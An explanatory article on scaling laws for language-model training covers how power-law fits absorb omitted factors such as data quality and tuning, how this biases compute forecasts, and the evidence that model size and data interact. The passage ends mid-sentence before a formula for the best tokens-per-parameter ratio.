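# Do power-law fits to AI training runs hide interacting factors, and what does that do to forecasts?

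## What does a scaling-law fit summarise, and what does it hold fixed?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers train a set of small models, fit a smooth curve to their measured performance, and extend the curve to estimate how well a much larger model should perform. Most of this work concerns large language models, because large training runs are so expensive that developers want to estimate the result before paying for one. The curve is usually a power law, which a few numbers fully specify. The runs used to fit it also share a network design, a mixture of training text and many settings, which the formula does not include as variables.

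### Loss, compute and the power law

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured on text outside the training set. A lower loss is better. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary has a loss of ln 32,000, about 10.4. A loss of 2 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 13.5%. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist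 Jakub Pachocki tracks progress by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it for transformers, the network design behind most language models. Each token takes about two operations per parameter on the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four on the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore uses roughly C = 6ND operations.

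The simplest power law for loss is

L = (Cc/C)^α

where Cc is a constant that sets the scale and α is the exponent, the fitted number that determines how fast loss falls as the input grows. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log Cc − α log C. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α, and predicting a bigger run amounts to extending the line. The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million times as much.

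A line like this can't go on forever, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would sometimes guess wrong. The loss that would remain with unlimited size and data is called the floor, or irreducible loss. A power law with a floor is L = E + A/C^α, where E is the floor and A is another fitted constant. On log-log axes, L − E then follows a straight line, while L itself bends and flattens. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that an error in the floor also distorts the exponent. This error is easy to make because nobody can measure the floor directly. Pachocki acknowledges this for OpenAI's own data in a list of caveats reproduced in Mint's *Explained*.

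### Two classic formulas

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When data was plentiful and only size held the model back, loss fell as N to the power −0.076, so that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. When size was ample and data was short, loss fell as D to the power −0.095. They joined the two into one formula:

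L = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to (Nc/N)^αN. With unlimited model size, the first term vanishes and the formula becomes (Dc/D)^αD. The four fitted numbers are the two exponents and the two scale constants, Nc and Dc. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives some theoretical reasons for choosing this form, but treats its good fit to the data as more important. The formula sets no floor on the loss. The measurements showed no bend, but the paper says the trend must eventually level off.

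Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported more than 400 runs at DeepMind, with models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is widely known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor, the second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite data. The law is additive because model size and data each lower the loss through a separate term. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

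DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With the published constants, the formula gives it a size penalty of about 0.052 and a data penalty of about 0.251, for a total loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is higher, about 0.083, but its data penalty falls to 0.163, and the total is 1.94. The formula therefore predicts a lower loss for the smaller model. The margin looks tiny only because the floor accounts for seven-eighths of the total.

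The exponents in the two formulas are not directly comparable. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 describes only the part of the loss above the floor, while the Kaplan exponent of 0.076 describes all of it, so the larger exponent does not by itself mean faster progress. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters would cut its size penalty by 21% but its total loss by less than 1%.

### How researchers make a fit and use it

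Researchers fix a network design, a dataset and training settings, then train a grid of models that differ in size and in number of training tokens, and record the final loss of each. A computer search then looks for the constants that bring the formula closest to all the recorded losses at once.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and observed loss using the Huber loss, an error measure that penalises large misses less heavily than squared error does, so that a few outlying runs would not distort the fit. When they set the measure to behave more like squared error, the formula fitted the small runs too closely and predicted the larger ones poorly. They also started the search from a grid of different initial values, because a five-parameter fit can settle on a solution that is only locally best.

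Developers want such a formula for two purposes. One is to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. At constant C = 6ND, making the model 1% larger leaves compute for about 1% less data. The size penalty then falls by about α% and the data penalty rises by about β%, so the best split is where α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. The ideal model size therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 0.46 with this method and near 0.5 with two others. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73, which would put much more of any added compute into model size.

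The fit's other use is extrapolation to runs larger than any it was fitted on. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, and got between 40 and 70 billion parameters. One method relied on runs at nine fixed budgets, and Gopher's was nearly 200 times the largest. The team tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

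That is good evidence that a fit to small runs can guide a much larger one, though it is one comparison at one scale, and the team acknowledged having no tests at intermediate scales. The fitted numbers may be less precise than reported. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the 0.46 above, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed their data, disputes the confidence intervals.

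Later work has made the check more routine. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) refitted the additive law to the Chinchilla runs, leaving out roughly the tenth that used the most compute, and then predicted the loss of those runs with a typical error of about 2%. That is impressive for a five-parameter formula extrapolating beyond the range of compute it was fitted to.

### The recipe inside the constants

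This accuracy depends on the recipe chosen at the start, which is everything the researchers hold fixed while they scale: the architecture, the data mixture, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), the schedule for its step size, and other settings. Bryant and Liu write that a fit is conditional on such choices, which "reshape the loss surface and are absorbed into the fitted constants."

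Some of this absorption is trivial. Kaplan and colleagues note that changing how text is split into tokens rescales the loss, which changes Nc and Dc, so they attach no fundamental meaning to either constant. This is harmless because nobody uses the value of Nc to make forecasts.

The Chinchilla fit includes a loss floor of 1.69, which no increase in model size or data is supposed to remove. That floor is specific to one dataset and one way of tokenising it. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, far below the floor, but the two figures come from different text. A reader who took 1.69 for a property of language would draw the wrong conclusion about later models.

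Even the Chinchilla test did not hold the training recipe entirely fixed. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser than Gopher, and its tokeniser and mixture of text were slightly different. Some of its lead may therefore come from those changes rather than from the better split between model size and data. The effect is probably modest, but comparing the two models cannot isolate it.

No settled theory explains where the power law comes from, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power-law fall in cross-entropy as unclear. Such a theory might also explain which parts of the training recipe matter and when the law will stop holding. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without following individual molecules, but they acknowledged that without a theory it is hard to know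 when to trust the formulas. Engineers know roughly where the ideal gas law fails and have corrections for it, whereas the limits of scaling laws have to be found by experiment.

### Effective compute

Forecasters have a further reason to want few numbers. Methods improve from year to year, so the same loss takes less compute than it used to, and this improvement in methods or data is what the literature calls algorithmic progress. Suppose a new technique reaches any given loss with a factor g less compute. In the one-input version of the law, the new curve is

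L = E + A/(gC)^α

If a new technique makes training g times as efficient, a developer using it with compute C can reach the same performance as one using the old technique with compute gC. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls the product gC "effective compute".

Effective compute lets a forecaster combine several trends into one. If physical compute grew fourfold a year and methods became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses investment in training and hardware prices to calculate the physical operations available each year, adjusts the total for algorithmic progress, and gives a probability for each year that someone trains a transformative model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill,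 Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses similar inputs. It models a system's time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and examines the effect of slower compute growth. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes half the time.

Using a single g assumes that it multiplies C by the same factor at every scale. It can then be folded into A, leaving the exponent and the floor unchanged, so the whole curve shifts left on a logarithmic plot without changing shape. Epoch AI itself calls this picture oversimplified, since a technique may help large runs more than small ones, in which case the slope changes and no single g exists. Better data may also change the slope.

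An omitted factor affects the loss but has no term of its own in the fit. A net term is a fitted number that combines the effect of its named input with the effects of omitted factors. For example, an exponent fitted to models from several different years may overstate the effect of compute because it includes gains from cleaner data. A forecast using that exponent can still be right if data quality keeps improving in step with compute, but it will be too optimistic if the data stops improving while compute keeps growing. Judging a forecast therefore requires asking whether the omitted factors will be related to size, data and compute in the predicted run as they were in the fitted runs, and how anyone could tell beforehand.

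## How can a few fitted numbers absorb a factor they do not name?

Where an omitted factor ends up in a fit depends on how it varied across the runs, and simple algebra is enough to show the main possibilities. Write R for the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor, and suppose that the true law is

R = A(qC)^(−α)

where C is compute and q is data quality, scored so that doubling q helps exactly as much as doubling C. The same symbol could stand for a better optimiser. A researcher who records R and C but not q will fit R = A′C^(−α′). The fitted A′ and α′ may then differ from the true A and α.

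### A factor that stays constant

If every run used the same data, q is a fixed number and the true law rearranges to

R = (A·q^(−α))·C^(−α)

The fitted exponent is correct, and the coefficient A′ = A·q^(−α) absorbs the data quality q. With α = 0.10, doubling data quality would make the coefficient about 7% smaller. Further runs on the same data could not separate A from q^(−α), but a forecaster does not need to separate them as long as the larger run uses the same data.

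Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. The model sizes in the Chinchilla paper differ by 3.6% to 15.2% from the sizes that a standard formula gives for the same network dimensions. To see how much a wrong size would matter, they multiplied every model size by the same constant, which they varied from a thousandth to a thousand, and refitted the additive law each time. The size coefficient absorbed the constant, as the algebra predicts, and the size exponent hardly moved. For the two smallest constants, the estimates became too uncertain to use.

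The absorbed constant still matters for some decisions, such as how many tokens to train on per parameter. The best ratio depends on the coefficient, so it changed with the constant, although it was the same at every compute budget.

### A factor that grows with compute

Developers who spend more on compute usually spend more on data as well. Suppose that quality rises as a power of compute, q = C^γ. Substituting this into the true law gives

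R = A·C^(−α(1+γ))

This is still an exact power law in C. Its exponent, α(1+γ), combines the effects of compute and the data that came with it.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let A = 0.5, α = 0.10 and γ = 0.3, and let C be compute as a multiple of the first run's. A fit on compute alone gives an exponent of 0.13 and matches every run up to C = 1,000 exactly. After that, quality stops improving.

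| Compute C | Data quality q | Reducible loss predicted by the fit | Actual reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| 100,000 | 7.9 | 0.112 | 0.129 |

At C = 100,000 the fit predicts 0.112, but the true value is 0.129. Reaching 0.112 takes compute of about 398,000, roughly four times what the fit forecast. On its old trend, quality would have reached 31.6 at C = 100,000, but it stayed at 7.9, so extra compute has to make up the missing factor of four. The shortfall is twofold at ten times the compute where quality stalled, fourfold at a hundred times and eightfold at a thousand times. If compute grows fourfold a year, a fourfold shortfall delays the result by about a year.

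The same error is small when measured in loss. With a floor of 1.69, as in the Chinchilla fit, the total loss would be 1.82 instead of the predicted 1.80, an error of less than 1%. Bryant and Liu's typical error was larger, about 2%, when they predicted the largest Chinchilla runs from the smaller ones. Because the exponents are so small, a fit can do well on a test of total loss while its compute forecast is wrong by a factor of four.

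The fit had no errors up to C = 1,000, so there was no sign of a problem. Compute alone with an exponent of 0.13 would produce the same runs, and so would a true compute exponent of 0.065 with quality rising in direct proportion to compute and supplying the other half. Once quality stalls, the loss at C = 100,000 is 0.112 if quality never mattered, 0.129 in the worked example and 0.151 if quality supplied half the exponent. Only runs in which quality and compute vary separately can distinguish these cases. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines a related question, whether scaling-law fits with nearly the same error on the data can make substantially different predictions.

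In the invented example, a researcher who fitted only the runs beyond C = 1,000 would find an exponent of 0.10, while one who fitted only the earlier runs would find 0.13. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports similar behavior in real fits, nearly all of which had parameters that were sensitive to the window of data chosen. A hidden factor whose trend changed is one possible cause, though a wrong estimate of the floor would have a similar effect.

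Schaeffer and colleagues also changed the exponent deliberately, by compressing or stretching the range of model sizes. They raised each size, relative to the average, to a power s. The fitted size exponent followed 0.35/s almost exactly, so halving s doubled it, while the floor and the data terms showed no systematic change. The recommended number of tokens per parameter had been steady, but it now drifted as the compute budget grew. The new fit was still good, and someone who had only the distorted sizes would have had little reason to doubt it.

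### A factor that changes how much compute helps

A power law absorbs an interaction less cleanly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that loss falls with an exponent of 0.10 on ordinary data and 0.14 on cleaner data, and that a researcher does equal numbers of runs on each at every compute level without recording which data each run used. A fit on compute alone then gives an exponent of 0.12, which is wrong for both groups.

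If the two kinds of run start out equal at C = 1, then by C = 1,000 the runs on ordinary data have about 15% more reducible loss than the fit predicts, and the runs on cleaner data have about 13% less. On a logarithmic scale the errors average zero at every compute level, so the fit looks sound overall. Sorting the runs by data type would show the two groups' errors growing in opposite directions. A researcher with no record of data type would see only scatter that widens with compute and might attribute it to noise.

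Once the factor is recorded, fitting each group separately solves the problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fits each network architecture separately, with its own exponent, and each curve accounts for at least 98% of the variation in reducible loss.

Sometimes the distortion varies with the named input, but too irregularly for one exponent to absorb it. Schaeffer and colleagues shifted the parameter count of every Chinchilla model by the same amount, up to about 40 million in either direction. The smallest model has 42 million parameters, so a shift of 40 million nearly doubles its size or nearly wipes it out, while changing the largest model by about 0.3%. The true slope then varies with model size, and the fitted exponent is a compromise. Across the range of shifts, the fitted size exponent went from 0.20 to 0.48 and the floor from 1.57 to 1.90.

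An offset like this is a realistic mistake because researchers disagree about whether to count embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers, toward model size. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Pearce and Song (2024) found a size exponent of 0.135 without embeddings and 0.366 with them.

Tuning effort is another factor whose effect depends on model size. Researchers tune a model by trying different hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the step size, chosen before training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after trying different numbers of random hyperparameter settings at each size. With 4 or 16 settings, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

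Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings therefore tends to tune small models worse than large ones, and some of the apparent benefit of size may come from this difference in tuning.

A bend in a line that should be straight can also be a sign of a hidden factor. Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, for two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The line levelled off at the top. They suspected that the cause was the balance between model size and training data, because the Llama 3.1 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters but all trained on the same text. When they replaced actual compute with the smaller amount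 a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss, the share of variation explained by a single common slope rose from 0.906 to 0.949. Some bend remained, and two families provide little evidence about its cause. Zhao recommends inspecting the errors of any fit, since a systematic pattern may indicate a change of regime, an effect of the data mixture or a problem with optimisation.

### Omitted-variable bias

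Statisticians know the growing factor as a case of omitted-variable bias. Williams (2015), in *Specification Error*, a set of lecture notes, starts from a correct model with two inputs, which can be written

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + error

and asks what happens to the first slope when a researcher leaves out x₂. On average the estimated slope becomes b₁ + b₂d, where d is the covariance of the two inputs divided by the variance of x₁. In words, d is the amount by which x₂ typically rises when x₁ rises by one unit.

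Taking logarithms turns a power law into a linear model of this kind. In the invented example, y is log R, x₁ is log C and x₂ is log q. Both slopes are −0.10, and d is 0.3 because quality rises as C^0.3. The slope on compute alone is −0.10 + (−0.10 × 0.3) = −0.13, of which −0.03 is bias.

The textbook *Introductory Econometrics* states that estimates remain unbiased if the omitted variables are uncorrelated with the included ones. A factor that is constant across runs meets this condition. So does data quality that varies between runs but is unrelated to compute. Such variation adds scatter to the fit but does not bias its slope.

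This is why it matters where the runs came from. In a planned set of runs, a researcher can hold the data fixed while changing compute. Among models published over several years, the larger ones also tend to be newer, with better data and methods, so compute and quality rise together.

The extra 0.03 is a bias only if the exponent is meant to measure how fast loss would fall if compute alone increased. If data quality keeps rising with compute as before, 0.13 is the correct exponent for forecasting loss.

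### Predicting without explaining

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that explanation and prediction call for different models. A model used to test a causal theory should match the real mechanism as closely as possible, but the model that best predicts new observations may have the wrong mechanism. Her extreme example is Ptolemaic astronomy, which navigators kept using long after astronomers had rejected its account of the heavens.

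The statistical reason is that prediction error has several sources. Shmueli splits the expected squared error of a prediction into the noise in the outcome, the squared bias from a wrong model, and the variance from estimating the model on a limited sample. Leaving out a real cause adds bias but also leaves fewer numbers to estimate, so it can reduce variance by more. For one omitted input, the smaller model predicts better when

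σ² > b₂²·S

where σ² is the variance of the noise, b₂ is the true effect of the omitted input, and S is the sum of squares of the part of that input which the included inputs do not already account for. In the invented example S is zero, because compute determines quality exactly, so with any noise at all the fit without q would predict better. The guarantee covers only conditions like those in the sample, and it lapses once quality stops following compute.

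This is a good argument for net terms, and there are practical ones too. When quality and compute have always risen together, giving quality its own term does not help, because we cannot tell from the data how much of the 0.13 belongs to each. Even the usual formula is hard to estimate well enough for a long extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues compared fits to independent samples of 128 runs. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because their estimates of the floor varied widely.

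Shmueli also points out that a predictive model can only use inputs whose values are available at the time of prediction. A forecaster may have a reasonable estimate of the compute in a run planned for two years from now but no idea how good its data will be.

A net term can mislead forecasts when its components stop changing together. In the invented example, if compute had stalled at 1,000 while quality doubled, the fit would have predicted no progress, but reducible loss would have fallen by about 7%. Forecasts of AI progress often use broader net terms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms into one growth rate for effective compute, which it puts at about tenfold a year. The single rate is a reasonable summary if all three trends continue, but readers cannot use it alone to work out what would happen if investment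 stopped growing.

Whitfill and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by stating what their net term contains. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon equals the growth rate of compute multiplied by

ε(1 + λ/β)

Here ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with methods held fixed, and λ/β is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more compute for experiments. The forecast can be made from the combined number, which is past growth in time horizon divided by past growth in compute. The predicted slowdown assumes that compute drives algorithmic progress, so if compute growth halves, growth in algorithmic efficiency also halves and the time horizon grows half as fast.

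Different assumptions about the components give different forecasts from the same history. When Whitfill and colleagues let research staff contribute to algorithmic progress and keep growing in number, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If algorithmic progress did not depend on compute, the slowdown would be about 25%, using the λ/β of 0.95 from their calculation with staff. All of these assumptions fit the past trend, so the trend can't show which one a forecaster should use.

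Evidence on the components is much weaker than evidence on their total. Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε from the Llama and Qwen families, where methods stayed nearly constant within each family, and then calculated how much algorithmic progress the historical trend would require. They estimated about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match earlier ones with less compute. It had too few starting models across different scales to test whether algorithmic gains are independent of the size of the training run, as a single multiplier assumes.

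## Do model size and data act independently?

The Chinchilla law also assumes that model size and training data act independently. It gives each a separate term, so the predicted benefit of a larger model cannot depend on how much text that model trains on. Researchers have measured the interaction between size and data more thoroughly than any other, partly because they can test it simply by training a grid of models that vary in size and data while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed.

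### What an additive law rules out

Any additive law has the form

L = E + f(N) + g(D)

where f and g can be any functions. The effect of making the model slightly larger is the derivative with respect to N, which is f′(N). Since D does not appear in it, differentiating again with respect to D gives

∂²L/∂N∂D = 0

The mixed derivative of loss with respect to model size and data measures how the benefit of a larger model changes as data grows. It is zero everywhere under an additive law, whatever constants the fit produces. With the published Chinchilla constants, for example, going from one to two billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.074 whether the model trains on ten billion tokens or ten trillion. The mixed derivative is not zero everywhere under the older formula from Kaplan and colleagues, because that formula adds its two terms and then raises the sum to a power.

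Four runs are enough to check the assumption. As an invented example, suppose the reducible loss is √(a + b), where a depends on model size and b depends on the amount of data. The larger model reduces a from 1 to 0.25, and the larger dataset reduces b from 1 to 0.25.

| | Less data | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.414 | 1.118 |
| Large model | 1.118 | 0.707 |

The larger model improves on the smaller one by 0.296 on the small dataset and by 0.411 on the large one. An additive law that matches the three smaller runs must predict 1.118 − 0.296 = 0.822 for the larger model on the large dataset, which is 0.115 too high. The best additive fit to all four runs is off by 0.029 on each. Its predictions are too high when model and data are both small or both large, and too low when one is large and the other small.

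The same thing happens more smoothly on a bigger grid. The fit absorbs effects that depend on size alone or data alone and leaves a saddle-shaped error, which is near zero in the middle and grows toward the corners, with opposite signs at neighbouring corners. The error roughly cancels along any row or column, so a researcher who looks only at average errors by model size will not notice it. A developer who keeps enlarging models after running out of new text moves toward the corner with large models and relatively little data, where an additive law would be too optimistic.

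### Measuring the interaction

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the largest public grid, about 1,000 models, for *Predictable Scale*. Model sizes and token counts rise by factors of √2. They compared each run with the run that used √2 times as much data and the same model size. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the floor and everything that depends on size alone. Under an additive law, the remaining differences would depend only on the amount of data, but they also varied systematically with model size. The gains from a larger model likewise varied with the amount of data.

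In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) estimated the mixed derivative itself. They used 404 of these runs, covering 25 model sizes from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and between 1 and 512 billion tokens. This set of runs is called the Farseer grid, after Li and colleagues' scaling law. At each point, they fitted a small curved surface to the nearest runs, giving closer runs more weight, and took the coefficient on the product of size and data as the estimate. The estimates were non-zero across the grid and mostly negative. A negative value means that size and data reinforce each other, so a larger model helps more when there is more text.

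The benefit of extra parameters depended mainly on the current number of parameters. It rose with data only as D^0.13, so ten times the data increased that benefit by about 35%. Ten times the parameters increased the benefit of extra data by about 17%. These interactions are small next to the direct effects. Either plot alone looks nearly additive, and simpler plots would have missed the interactions.

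Second derivatives are hard to estimate from scattered runs, and Videau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to noise and to the choice of neighbourhood. They also plot absolute values, which would be positive even if the estimates were only noise. The estimates' consistent sign is therefore better evidence of an interaction than their being nonzero, and the law's success on held-out runs is better evidence still.

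Measured per doubling of each input, the interaction between model size N and data D shrinks slowly, as about N^−0.1 and D^−0.1. The mixed derivative falls much faster, roughly as N^−1.1 and D^−1.1, mostly because it measures the effect of adding single parameters and single tokens, and one extra parameter matters less in a bigger model.

### One extra exponent

The Skaling law adds one number to the Chinchilla formula:

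L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the additive law. When k is between 0 and 1, as in the invented example above (k = 0.5), the mixed derivative is negative, which matches the measurements. With unlimited data, the reducible loss falls as N^(−kα), rather than N^(−α) as in the Chinchilla law, so α values from the two laws are not directly comparable.

With the single outer exponent, the predicted loss always falls as either input grows. Videau and colleagues explain that a more obvious fix, adding a term in the product of N and D to the additive law, lacks this property. The new term needs a negative coefficient to produce a negative mixed derivative, so it raises the predicted loss as the model grows. The measurements imply that this effect fades more slowly with model size than the main benefit does, so for large models on little data the formula would eventually predict that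 adding parameters makes the loss worse.

The team tested the law on the Farseer grid and on 134 runs of their own (the Meta grid), with 15 model sizes from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters. They fitted each law repeatedly on different subsets and measured the average percentage error on the runs left out. Some of these runs were inside the fitted range, some had larger models, some had more data, and the "far" runs exceeded the range in both. The Farseer grid had seven far runs, with models of up to 25 billion parameters. The Meta grid had three, at about ten times the compute of its largest other run.

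| Held-out runs | Additive law | Farseer law | Skaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid, inside | 0.77% | 1.73% | 0.41% |
| Farseer grid, larger models | 1.48% | 2.37% | 0.47% |
| Farseer grid, more data | 1.98% | 4.13% | 0.88% |
| Farseer grid, far | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| Meta grid, inside | 0.81% | 1.66% | 0.33% |
| Meta grid, larger models | 0.83% | 0.90% | 0.39% |
| Meta grid, more data | 1.44% | 4.45% | 0.58% |
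| Meta grid, far | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |

The additive law accounts for more than 99% of the variation in loss inside the grid on both datasets, but its errors on larger runs are up to six times as big.

The gap widened when Videau and colleagues fitted only the low-compute edges of each grid: the smallest models on many amounts of data, and many model sizes on little data. This L-shaped set used about a tenth of the compute on the Farseer grid and a fifth on the Meta grid. The additive law's far error rose to 9.82% on the Farseer grid and 14.63% on the Meta grid, while the Skaling law's was 1.51% and 1.15%. The gap widened because, as in the four-run example, the L-shaped set contains only the three corners that take less compute, and the additive law's prediction for the fourth has to come from them.

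An independent check came the same month from OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. They tried a range of learning rates (the size of each update step) and batch sizes for each combination of model size and data, and kept the best run. They then fitted the laws to the smaller models and predicted the loss of the 1.7-billion-parameter models. The additive law had a typical error of 0.0174 in loss, compared with 0.0056 for the Skaling law. The additive law's errors also followed the expected pattern, rising with data for small models and falling with data for large ones.

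Their k was 0.41, the same as on the Farseer grid, although the text, tokeniser and learning-rate schedule were different. The Meta grid gave 0.31. The test extrapolates only to a held-out model about 1.7 times the size of the next largest, and Ajroldi and colleagues say it is unclear whether such laws hold much beyond an order of magnitude.

Before the Skaling paper, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) used the same formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* to study how small models learn from the predictions of larger ones. They report in a footnote that leaving the outer exponent free significantly improved the fit and extrapolation. They suggest this may be due to how they set learning rates across model sizes, so they did not treat the interaction as a general property of language models.

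### The floor and the training recipe

The extra exponent cut the error on the far runs from 5.17% to 0.70% for the Meta grid, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% for the Farseer grid. The Farseer improvement is smaller than the variation between repeated fits.

The floor is part of the explanation. Videau and colleagues refitted both laws to the difference in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels the floor, and then estimated the floor from what was left over. In each pair, one run had at least as much data and as many parameters as the other and reached a lower loss. On the Farseer grid, this cut the additive law's far error from 2.46% to 0.79%, below the 1.55% that the Skaling law reached with the same method. On the Meta grid, the additive law improved only to 3.67%, while the Skaling law reached 0.41%.

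The additive law's far errors on the Farseer grid therefore seem to come more from a badly estimated floor than from the missing interaction. The two problems are related, though, because the easiest way for an additive law to account for the bending of the loss surface is with a higher floor. However, the refit raised the additive law's error on the Farseer runs with more data, from 1.98% to 2.61%.

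Allowing for the interaction lowered the estimated floor in every dataset where k was well below 1. It fell from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer grid, from 1.75 to 1.14 on the Meta grid, and from 1.42 to 1.03 in the OpenEuroLLM runs. (Farseer's error is in bits per character, so its floors are not comparable with the others.) On the Meta grid, a model at the additive floor would typically give the correct token a probability of about 17%, and a model at the Skaling floor about 32%. A forecaster who took the additive floor as the limit of scaling would rule out a large improvement because of one assumption about the formula.

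The lower floors are not reliable either. A smaller k makes the reducible loss decay more slowly, which looks much like a higher floor over the range of the data, and none of Videau and colleagues' runs is large enough to tell the two apart. They therefore do not treat 0.03 as evidence that the floor is practically zero. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem with extrapolation from very small models.

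On some data the interaction is weak. On the original Chinchilla runs k was 0.77, and on a grid of models trained on computer code it was between 0.77 and 0.90. On both, the Skaling law did only about as well as the additive one. On the Chinchilla runs, its error was slightly higher for larger models (1.28% against 1.16%) and slightly lower for more data (0.51% against 0.63%).

Videau and colleagues think tuning partly explains why the datasets disagree. They warn that the shape of the loss surface is highly sensitive to how well each run is tuned, and that a badly tuned grid can weaken the apparent interaction. If they are right, k is also a net term that combines a real interaction between size and data with tuning effects that vary with scale, and a value from one laboratory's runs may not carry over to another's.

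### Predicting along a fixed ratio

Developers often keep the number of tokens per parameter constant as they scale up, and predict loss from compute alone. The Skaling law itself gives a reason to expect this to work. If a developer divides every compute budget in the best way, the law reduces to

L = E + G/C^m, with m = kαβ/(α + β)

where G is a constant. This is an ordinary power law with a floor. The interaction has not gone away, but k is now inside the exponent, where it does no harm as long as the developer stays on that path. For the OpenEuroLLM runs m is 0.084. At a fixed ratio that is not the best one, the result is the same if α equals β, and otherwise a curve close to a power law.

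Videau and colleagues tested this on 14 fixed ratios of tokens to parameters from the Farseer grid. At each ratio, they held out the eight runs that used the most compute, 112 in all, and fitted a separate compute power law to the remaining runs. They fitted the other laws once, to the remaining runs from all ratios together. Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, near the optimum, the compute power law had an average error of 0.77% and the Skaling law 0.88%. The power law's error varied by 0.39 points from ratio to ratio, so the two nearly tied, even though the power law has no interaction term. The additive law did badly, with an error of 3.47%.

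The Skaling law had lower error than the power law away from the optimum. With fewer than about 7 tokens per parameter, its error was 0.45%, against 1.32% for the power law. Above 56 tokens per parameter, the errors were 0.42% and 0.86%, respectively.

This helps a forecaster studying one developer with a stable recipe, but problems arise when the ratio of data to model size changes. As Busbridge and colleagues describe, developers now often train small models on far more data than the optimum, because small models are cheaper to run once trained. A compute power law fitted at the old ratio can't predict the loss at the new one, and must be refitted to runs at that ratio.

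### How many tokens per parameter?

The choice of formula also changes the advice about how to divide compute. Raising the sum to the power k does not move its minimum, so the additive and Skaling laws share the same equation for the best ratio:

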